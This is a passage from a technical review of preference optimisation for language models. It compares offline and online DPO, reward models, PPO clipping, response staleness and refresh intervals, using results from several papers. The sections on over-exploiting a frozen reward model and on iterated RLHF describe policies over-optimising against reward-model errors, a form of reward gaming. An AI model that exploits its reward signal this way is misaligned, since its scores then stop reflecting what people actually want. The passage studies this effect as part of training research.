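With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20, which is still very loose. A policy that always gives one response has a KL divergence of 20 if the reference policy gives that response with probability 1 in 485 million, so $C_{\text{local}}$ can be enormous too. The argument also depends on bounded rewards. Developers can clip a reward model's scores, but DPO's implied rewards have no natural limit, so part of the separation comes from the reward model rather than from the new responses.

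Song and colleagues tested the role of new responses with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each update, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs, samples new responses from the current policy, and uses those responses only to estimate a KL penalty. It has no reward model and collects no new labels. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, it gave these results after one pass over the preference data:

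| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also kept the KL divergence lower than DPO did over five passes, so unlabelled responses may make it safer to reuse stored labels. But its win rate remained below PPO's. Song and colleagues suggest that the reward model may generalise better than the policy, a possibility their theory doesn't cover.

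### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues examined whether the reward model explains the rest of the advantage. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout. In what they call online DPO, the policy wrote 25 responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. That reward model was trained on the same human labels that offline DPO used. The table uses figures from a later version of their paper, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, to show how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones.

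| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| One pass of DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Two passes of DPO | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| One pass of DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the smaller model, a second pass over the human labels raised DPO's win rate by 2.5 percentage points. The same number of updates on new responses, labelled by the reward model, raised it by 9.6 points.

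Despite its name, the method is a form of iterative DPO, because the policy generated all the responses for each round before training on them. It also selects pairs by score, as 01.AI did for Yi-Lightning. The experiment shows that a reward model can make the same labels more useful, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of sampling from the current policy.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so limited data can be enough to train a good reward model. Training a policy against that model then restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, whereas DPO has to search all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO without its reference policy would find the same policy as the two-stage method if it could restrict its search in the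 same way. The gain comes from an assumption, built into the network and its training, that the right reward function is probably simple, rather than from new information about human preferences.

They set this against several rival explanations:

- **More data makes optimisation easier.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO raised the win rate by only about half a point on each model.
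- **Reward models benefit more from varied data.** The researchers replaced the human dataset with a narrower one, in which only the supervised model wrote responses and GPT-4o labelled them. Adding a round of online DPO after offline DPO still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.
- **DPO fails to enforce the KL penalty.** Both methods used the same penalty, yet the gap remained. This is weaker evidence against Song and colleagues than it appears, because the same formula constrains a policy better when the policy itself wrote the responses.
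- **Reward models generalise better.** They did predict held-out labels better than DPO's implied rewards, and they were better at picking the best of several new responses. Swamy and colleagues accept this but argue that it needs an explanation of its own.

Some direct evidence suggests that judging summaries is simple. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of its responses nearly as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better.

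Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage would disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the model had to summarise each post in two words, and online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another, the score measured overlap with a human summary that the model couldn't see. Online DPO lowered that score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO raised it to 0.358. The prediction held both times, but the second result may have another explanation, because a reward model can't easily predict overlap with a hidden text, and an inaccurate reward model would help little whatever the reason for its usual advantage.

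Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute a related claim, that DPO's implied rewards are less accurate because a policy must learn to generate correct answers as well as recognize them. They prove that a policy's implied reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$, while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. If correct answers start with a total probability of one in a billion, the policy's implied reward can rank them all above the incorrect ones while the policy still generates a correct answer only about once in 45,000 tries.

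They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the Pythia-1B policy's implied rewards ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the policy generated no valid routes.

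Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of implied rewards to their reliance on particular words. Raising the probability of one response may not raise the probability of a paraphrase. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, which is likely to be similar for a response and its paraphrase. In tests with six models of up to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models did better on paraphrased and translated responses. Implied rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

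These findings weaken Swamy and colleagues' account of why reward models are more accurate. There is still a reason for a second stage, because a policy that has learned to judge responses may write bad ones. Tang and colleagues' offline policies, for example, didn't reliably write better responses as they became better judges.

### Over-exploiting a frozen reward model

A frozen reward model reuses old judgements even when the policy uses each new label only once. In Tang and colleagues' standard online run, one preference model labelled 4,000 batches of 32 pairs, or 128,000 pairs in total, and the policy used each pair once, for a reuse count of 1. But the same stored judgements determined all of these labels, so any mistake in the preference model affected every batch. A one-pass guarantee for such labels would cover agreement with the preference model, not with people.

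Training also favours responses that the reward model overrates. If 1,000 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are random with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring response will typically score about 1.6 above average. A policy that maximises the score will favour that response, and sampling more responses from the policy won't reveal the error, because the same reward model scores them.

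Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate on the online policy's responses during the policy's training, as those responses grew less like the ones the model had been trained on. This may help explain why the online policy's win rate eventually fell, as the offline policy's did.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the usual remedy, collecting new preference labels after a certain number of policy updates. It adds that errors can become hard to correct once the policy's responses stop varying, because the judges then have no better alternative to choose.

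### Refitting with the old labels

Refitting the reward model can help even without new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the fact that a reward model usually can't represent human preferences perfectly. The reward model that best fits preferences over the starting policy's responses therefore differs from the one that best fits preferences over the current policy's responses. Even unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses wouldn't remove the resulting error.

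Their method, OCRM, gives more weight to stored pairs that the current policy $\pi$ would be likely to write. If the starting policy $\pi_1$ wrote the pair, its weight in the reward model's loss is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

With these weights, the average loss over the starting policy's pairs equals the average over pairs from the current policy. Computing the weights requires no judge or new responses. Refitting after every policy update would take too long, so Ackermann and colleagues refit once every fixed number of updates. In their experiments on Reddit summaries and a chatbot task, the method outperformed DPO and PPO with a frozen reward model.

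The weights can become very uneven. If the current policy gives each token 1% more probability than the starting policy did, a pair of 200-token responses has a weight of about 54. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, because a few pairs can dominate the loss. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 evens them out but makes the correction less exact. Reweighting can't supply the missing judgements if no stored pair resembles what the policy now generates.

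Reusing labels also complicates the guarantee. Standard bounds of this kind treat the weights as fixed before anyone collects the labels. Here the weights depend on the current policy, which has already trained against a reward model fitted to the same labels, so this setting also lacks the independence that the one-pass proof for DPO needed.

### Refitting with new labels

In *iterated RLHF*, developers collect new labels on the latest policy's responses, refit the reward model and train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examines whether to keep the labels from earlier rounds. The experiments ran for four rounds, with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of human judges, added labels for 1,000 prompts.

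Keeping all the old labels worked best, but part of the benefit probably came from the larger dataset. By the fourth round, the reward model had four times as many labels as one trained only on the latest batch. A third option, which sampled from every round but kept the dataset the same size as the latest batch, did only slightly better than using the latest labels alone. This suggests that the number of labels mattered more than the mix of rounds.

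In every round of this comparison, the policy restarted from the supervised model, so it again produced the kinds of responses that the early labels covered. This may have made the old labels more useful than they would be to a policy that continued training from the previous round.

Keeping old labels also means reusing them. Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes, so a label from the first round had gone through 20 passes by the end of the fourth round. But every refit started from the same base model, so no reward model used the label more than five times. Refitting this way doesn't build up overfitting in the reward model's parameters, whereas 20 consecutive passes might.

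New labels greatly reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the policy's true score fell sharply and became negative once its KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive at high KL divergence for all three ways of combining the labels. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds did no better than using only the latest one when the models were small, but with the 160-million-parameter models it did nearly as well as keeping all the labels.

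Refitting the reward model didn't always fix a policy that had exploited an earlier reward model. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then its responses had become less varied. Starting from a blend of earlier policies led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most severely did not recover. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice, although it discarded whatever the policy had learned in earlier rounds.

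## How often must responses be refreshed, and how long can they be reused?

Refreshing responses every 10 updates can work about as well as refreshing them at every update, and both usually work much better than never refreshing. A policy can also learn from responses that are dozens of updates old, though training then becomes less stable unless the developer lowers the learning rate or changes the algorithm. However, a weak model may learn more from a fixed dataset of stronger models' responses than from fresh responses of its own.

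### Refresh intervals from one to never

Offline and online training are two ends of a scale that measures how often responses are refreshed. Fully online training generates new responses before every update, while fully offline training never refreshes them. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO at different refresh intervals. A separate copy of the policy generated the responses, and they replaced it with the latest version every 1, 5, 10 or 100 updates, or never. For comparison, they also used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares each response's score with the average for other responses to the same prompt.

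In the mathematics runs, a program checked the policy's final answers. Each preference pair combined a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. If the policy's answers to a problem were all correct or all wrong, training skipped that problem. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three sets of test problems.

| Method | Refresh interval | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
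| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The differences between intervals of 1, 10 and 100 are about the size of the standard errors, which are 1.1 to 1.2 points on Math500 and around 5 on AMC23. The gap between these runs and offline DPO is clearest on NuminaMath, where it is about 3 points, with standard errors of about half a point. These errors come from sampling 50 answers to each problem, so they don't include variation between training runs.

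For instruction following, Lanchantin and colleagues took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the policy's responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed the preference pair. Two versions of GPT-4 then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark.

| Method | Refresh interval | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
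|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Never | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(The paper seems to swap the headings of the two middle columns, since a later table lists some of the same figures the other way round.)

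Offline DPO achieved less than half the online gain on AlpacaEval with the GPT-4-1106 judge, and about a quarter with GPT-4o. Scores with an interval of 10 were close to those with an interval of 1 on every measure except Arena-Hard with GPT-4o. On this task, though, an interval of 100 made training too unstable to use.

### Reused prompts and a moving reference policy

The instruction-following runs used only 1,000 prompts. With batches of 32 and 1,500 updates, each prompt came up about 48 times, but the online run still used each pair only once. A refresh interval of 10 updates covers 320 prompts, about a third of the list. With an interval of 100, the same outdated policy would answer each prompt about three times before the next refresh.

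Lanchantin and colleagues don't specify whether the starting policy wrote new responses for each pass of the offline run or the run trained on the same stored pairs 48 times. If it reused the pairs, some of its disadvantage could come from repetition rather than from the age of its responses. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out prompts, which would have limited the damage from overfitting late in training.

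In the mathematics experiments, the online and semi-online runs replaced the reference policy with the current policy each time they refreshed the responses, whereas the offline run kept the original. As with REBEL, updating the reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, so this difference may explain part of the 5-point gap on Math500. It can't explain the gap in instruction following, where every run kept the original reference policy.

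In mathematics, keeping the reference fixed sometimes caused the online policy's answers to become extremely short and its validation reward to fall. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token, dropped sharply in all the mathematics runs that refreshed their responses. A policy with very low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time, which leaves fewer pairs to learn from.

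Online training on one task could also harm another. After online DPO on WildChat alone, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

### How PPO reuses a batch

In online DPO as Guo and colleagues defined it, each fresh pair contributes to one update. PPO usually makes several updates on each batch of fresh responses, and corrects for the fact that the policy changes in the meantime:

1. The current policy writes a batch of responses, and the software stores the probability it gave each token.
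2. A reward model scores the responses. The software converts the scores into an advantage $A$ for each token, which is positive if the result was better than expected and negative if it was worse.
3. Before each update, the software computes the importance ratio $\rho$, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its stored probability.
4. The update increases the average of the following quantity over all the tokens:

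$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

5. After a few updates, the software discards the batch and the policy writes a new one.

The ratio makes it possible to use old responses in place of new ones. Suppose the policy gave responses A and B equal probability when it generated the batch, and now gives them 60% and 40%. If A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, the batch average is 0.5, but the current policy's average is 0.6. Multiplying A's reward by $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ and B's by $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ corrects the batch average to $0.5 \times 1.2 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0 = 0.6$.

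Clipping limits how much the policy can increase its objective by moving away from the policy that generated the batch. For example, if a token had a probability of 10% when it was generated and has an advantage of 1, then with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ its contribution to the objective stops increasing once its probability reaches 12%.

| Probability now | Ratio | Clipped ratio | Value used | Does the token still affect the update? |
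|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 11% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | Yes |
| 12.5% | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.20 | No |
| 7.5% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Yes |

At 12.5%, the value stays at 1.20 even if the probability grows further, so the gradient is zero. At 7.5%, the probability has moved in the wrong direction, and taking the minimum keeps the gradient so that training can correct it. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient becomes zero once the ratio falls below 0.8. P²O does not stop updates in this way.

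Clipping has no effect on the first update, when every ratio is 1. It also doesn't guarantee that ratios stay between 0.8 and 1.2, because the tokens share parameters and an update on one can change the probability of another.

### Why the correction weakens

Weighting responses by the importance ratio keeps the estimated update correct on average, but the estimate becomes less reliable as the policy drifts from the one that generated the responses. As with OCRM's weights, small changes in token probabilities multiply over a whole response, so a few responses can dominate the update.

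Effective sample size measures this. For weights $w_i$, it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals the number of responses if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single response dominates. Suppose a batch has 512 responses of 200 tokens, and the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of $s$. The effective sample size is then roughly $512\,e^{-200s^2}$.

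| Typical change in a token's probability | Effective number of responses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 311 |
| 10% | 69 |
| 15% | 6 |

This happens in real training too. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a falling effective sample size reliably predicted noisier gradients on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and it also subtracts a baseline from the rewards to reduce noise. Training remained stable even with responses 128 updates old.

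PPO avoids enormous weights by using a separate ratio for each token, but this makes the correction incomplete because each ratio leaves out the change in the probability of the preceding text. If every token in a 200-token response becomes 1% less likely, each ratio is 0.99, well inside the clipping range, but the whole response becomes about 7.5 times less likely.

Reusing responses is also harder to justify theoretically with GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the usual proof for token-level ratios relies on a separate advantage for each token, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same one. They therefore used GRPO only with a refresh interval of 1. Many developers still reuse responses with GRPO, and Lambert notes that recent results with language models tend to fall slightly outside what the proofs cover.

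### Asynchronous training

Even developers who use each response only once may prefer to train on slightly old ones, because generation is slow. In ordinary online training, the hardware for updates sits idle while the policy generates responses, and one very long response can delay a whole batch. In asynchronous training, one group of processors generates the next batch while another updates the policy on the previous batch, so the responses are at least one update old when they are used for training.

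In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much staleness different methods could tolerate. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model of the same size. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges. The policy generated enough responses for $N$ updates at a time, with $N$ between 1 and 64. Every run had 256 updates, so at $N = 64$ the policy generated responses only four times.

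PPO worked best at $N = 1$ and nearly as well at $N = 2$, but its win rate fell steadily as $N$ increased further. The curve of win rate against KL divergence was about the same at every $N$, so stale responses seemed to slow PPO's progress along the curve without increasing the divergence needed to reach a given win rate.

Online DPO was more robust than PPO and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. It uses two responses per prompt, so Noukhovitch and colleagues tested whether the second response explained the advantage. A Best-of-2 method, which also generates two responses but trains only on the better one, lost much of its performance as $N$ grew. They suggest that DPO is robust because it compares a better response with a worse one. Tang and colleagues' results are evidence against this explanation, since their Best-of-2 loss performed well on shuffled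 data and IPO, which also compares two responses, did not.

Larger policies were also less affected by staleness. With 2.8 billion parameters, even the run at $N = 64$ ended close to the best result. Enlarging the reward model did not reduce the effect of staleness.

Noukhovitch and colleagues used a full asynchronous system to train Llama-3.1-8B as a chatbot about 40% faster than with ordinary online training, and GPT-4 rated the two chatbots equally. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics, the speed-up was about 70%. They also tried methods for further savings when either generation or training was the bottleneck, but these reduced performance.

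### Staleness in reasoning models

Since 2024, most research on stale responses has used GRPO and related algorithms on tasks where a program can check the answer. These experiments have no preference pairs or learned reward model, so they show how old responses affect the policy but not how reuse affects noisy labels.

Stale responses still harm training in newer models. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports experiments in which Qwen3-8B-Base was updated 4, 8 or 16 times per batch of generated responses. After 1,600 updates, all three algorithms tested had lower average accuracy with 16 updates per batch than with 4, though the runs with 16 needed only 100 rounds of generation instead of 400. In *BAPO* (2025), staler responses led to a faster loss of entropy, more clipped tokens and less stable training.

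Most tokens in a stale response may still be harmless. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, 80% to 95% of tokens passed a test for being effectively on-policy, even with 16 updates per batch. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to tokens from below-average responses that the current policy has already made much less likely. The usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 stops training from making these tokens even less likely, but on very stale data it also blocks useful updates. Widening the range to 0–5 restored fast learning at first, which shows that the old responses still contained useful information, but a lower limit of 0 never stops the harmful updates.

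How stale a response is depends on both the number of updates since it was generated and the learning rate, because a higher learning rate moves the policy further in each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the refresh interval $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$ together on Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Training stayed stable as long as the product $S\eta$ was below a roughly constant limit. If the highest stable learning rate is $10^{-6}$ at an interval of 16, then at an interval of 64 it should be about $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, which moves the policy about the same distance between refreshes.

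Above the limit, the number of updates before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. A run that would collapse after 500 updates would last for about 1,000 at half the learning rate, unless the change brought it below the limit. A developer who stopped after 800 updates might wrongly conclude that the lower rate had prevented collapse. These rules come from GRPO, so they may not apply to DPO, but they suggest that Lanchantin and colleagues' intervals are specific to their learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

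Some algorithms tolerate far more reuse. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) describes stable training with 24 updates on the same batch for diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually filling in a whole passage. The method weights responses by comparing a fixed target distribution with the policy that generated them. Neither changes between updates, so the weights don't become more extreme as the current policy changes.

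Reinforcement learning researchers often keep past data in a replay buffer, from which training can draw the same examples many times. Wolf and colleagues similarly trained each new reward model on preference labels from all earlier rounds. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method, which can train a policy on earlier samples, matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming while needing fewer samples. Reuse is less risky here than with a single judge's opinion, because the correctness of a mathematical answer doesn't change when training reuses it.

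### When a fixed dataset works better

In Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs, the starting version of the policy generated the old responses. A fixed dataset can instead come from stronger models, and its responses may then be better than any the policy can write.

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared static pairs of UltraFeedback responses with on-policy pairs of each model's own responses, using three models. The same preference model labelled both kinds of pair. The researchers trained each model with two rounds of DPO, testing every combination of static and on-policy pairs across the rounds. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

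| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Static | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Static | Static | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Static | On-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy | Static | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

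Llama, which Meta had already trained extensively to follow instructions, always gained more from its own responses than from static pairs. This agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' results for its successor. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, gained more than twice as much from static pairs as from its own responses in the first round, but its own responses worked better after that. Phi-2 did slightly better with static pairs throughout, but the differences are too small to support a conclusion.

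Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages, which they call preference injection and preference fine-tuning. In the first, the model writes few good responses and needs varied examples to learn what the judge prefers. In the second, it already writes reasonably well and gains more from high-quality responses.

To test this explanation, they trained Zephyr on responses that Llama had written, which were off-policy for Zephyr but better and less varied than the static ones. In the first round, Llama's responses raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own responses (5.6) and much less than the static pairs (12.7). When the first round had used static pairs, Llama's responses added 8.6 points in the second, compared with 3.0 for more static pairs and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. Since Llama's responses and Zephyr's own did about equally badly in the first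 round, the age or authorship of the responses can't explain that round's result. In the second round, on-policy responses did have an advantage over good responses from another model.

Besides variety, the quality of the winning responses may also help explain the first round. UltraFeedback includes responses from GPT-4, so the winning response in a pair can be excellent even if the average quality is low.

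Sun and colleagues also propose a test for choosing between the two sources. For each prompt, the preference model compares two of the policy's own responses with two static ones. If the static responses win most of these comparisons, the developer should train on them. The policy's own responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and the test correctly predicted the better source for each in the first round. After a round of training on static pairs, the win rate of Zephyr's own responses rose to 66%. The test failed once, when Zephyr's own responses won 58% of comparisons after a round of training on them, but static pairs still helped it more.

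Qwen2.5-1.5B showed a similar pattern, with its win rate rising from 5.4% to 7.2% with static pairs and falling to 4.9% with its own responses. Both sources lowered Pythia-6.9B's win rate in the first round, but static pairs lowered it less. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC, most of the results still fitted the two stages, but Llama's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when training switched from static to on-policy pairs.

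### The quality of the preferred response

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that good winning responses can matter more than fresh ones. The study used a reward model to sort responses to the same prompts into five quality levels, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations. On UltraFeedback, with the worst response always as the loser, improving the winner from the second-lowest level to the best raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best response always as the winner, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever loser was used.

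They also considered a partly online method in which the winners are fixed and the current policy writes the losers. In this case, DPO is close to supervised fine-tuning on the winners. While margins are small, $\sigma(-u)$ is about one half, so the average gradient of the loss is roughly

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y_l \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

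The second average is zero, because it equals the gradient of the policy's total probability, which is always 1. So only the winners affect the average update, apart from a small term that acts like a KL penalty. In the experiments, this version of online DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the same winners.

The result doesn't apply to ordinary online DPO, where the policy generates both responses and the preferred ones improve as it does. But refreshing only the rejected responses seems to add little if the preferred ones never change.

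A small amount of fresh data still improved win rates. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy, using the model's own responses as losers, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality winners and from 25.8% to 27.7% with low-quality ones. Increasing the share to 20% did not raise it further. Truthfulness scores fell by about two points in the runs with high-quality winners.

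These findings seem to conflict with Tang and colleagues' offline policy, which barely improved when it trained on pairs from a much stronger policy. Pan and colleagues' theory offers a possible explanation. If winners and losers are drawn independently, with distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

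DPO learns from how much more often a response appears as a winner than as a loser. If the same strong policy writes both, most of its good qualities appear equally often in winners and losers, so DPO gets little signal to learn them. Pairing strong responses with weak ones avoids this problem.

### An offline research agent

The case for fixed data is strongest when each response takes a lot of work to generate. A research agent, for example, may have to make many web searches to answer one question. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent without online reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned it on 33,000 successful search sessions from proprietary models, then used DPO on about 21,000 preference pairs.

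On BrowseComp-ZH, a benchmark of difficult web searches in Chinese, the finished OffSeeker agent scored 26.6%. WebSailor-32B, which is four times the size and had online training, scored 25.5%. But WebExplorer-8B, which is OffSeeker's size and also had online training, scored 31.8%. Across the six benchmarks, OffSeeker did better than WebExplorer on three and worse on three.

Most of OffSeeker's ability came from supervised fine-tuning, since DPO added only 2.4 points on BrowseComp-ZH and between 1.0 and 3.9 on the other benchmarks. Online reinforcement learning raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter version of WebSailor from 28.3% to 44.1% but lowered that of another agent, DeepDive-9B, from 15.7% to 15.1%. These agents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of online training.

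OffSeeker's preference pairs were also close to on-policy at the start of DPO, because the fine-tuned agent generated them and a language model then scored them. Its success is therefore little evidence of how well pairs from unrelated sources would work. It is also unclear how many times the pairs were reused. Zhou and colleagues report one pass, but 200 updates with batches of 512 would require nearly five passes over 21,000 pairs.

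### The cost of refreshing

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained a similar agent with GRPO for 50 updates. Each update took 20 to 30 minutes, for a total of roughly 17 to 25 hours, and the web searches cost about $350. They count the search cost of their own training as zero, but this leaves out the searches needed to build the dataset. Their research questions required about 11 tool calls each, so 33,000 sessions would involve around 370,000 calls. If every call were a search, these would cost about $370 at the same price of $1 per thousand. But other developers can use the finished dataset without paying for those searches again, whereas fresh responses from one policy soon become stale for another.

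With a reuse count of 1, a run of 1,500 updates with batches of 32 needs 48,000 labelled pairs at any refresh interval. Training has to wait for new pairs 1,500 times at an interval of 1, 150 times at an interval of 10, and 15 times at an interval of 100. A reward model can label a batch almost at once, but if people needed a day for each round, labelling would take about five months at an interval of 10 and about two weeks at an interval of 100.

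Frequent refreshing is therefore practical mainly with an automatic judge. A developer who relies on human labels has more reason to use long intervals or to reuse each label several times. Longer intervals also make generation more efficient, since the policy can answer all of an interval's prompts in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that lengthening the interval from 1 update to 10 reduces quality only slightly, so refreshing at every update may not be worth the extra waiting.
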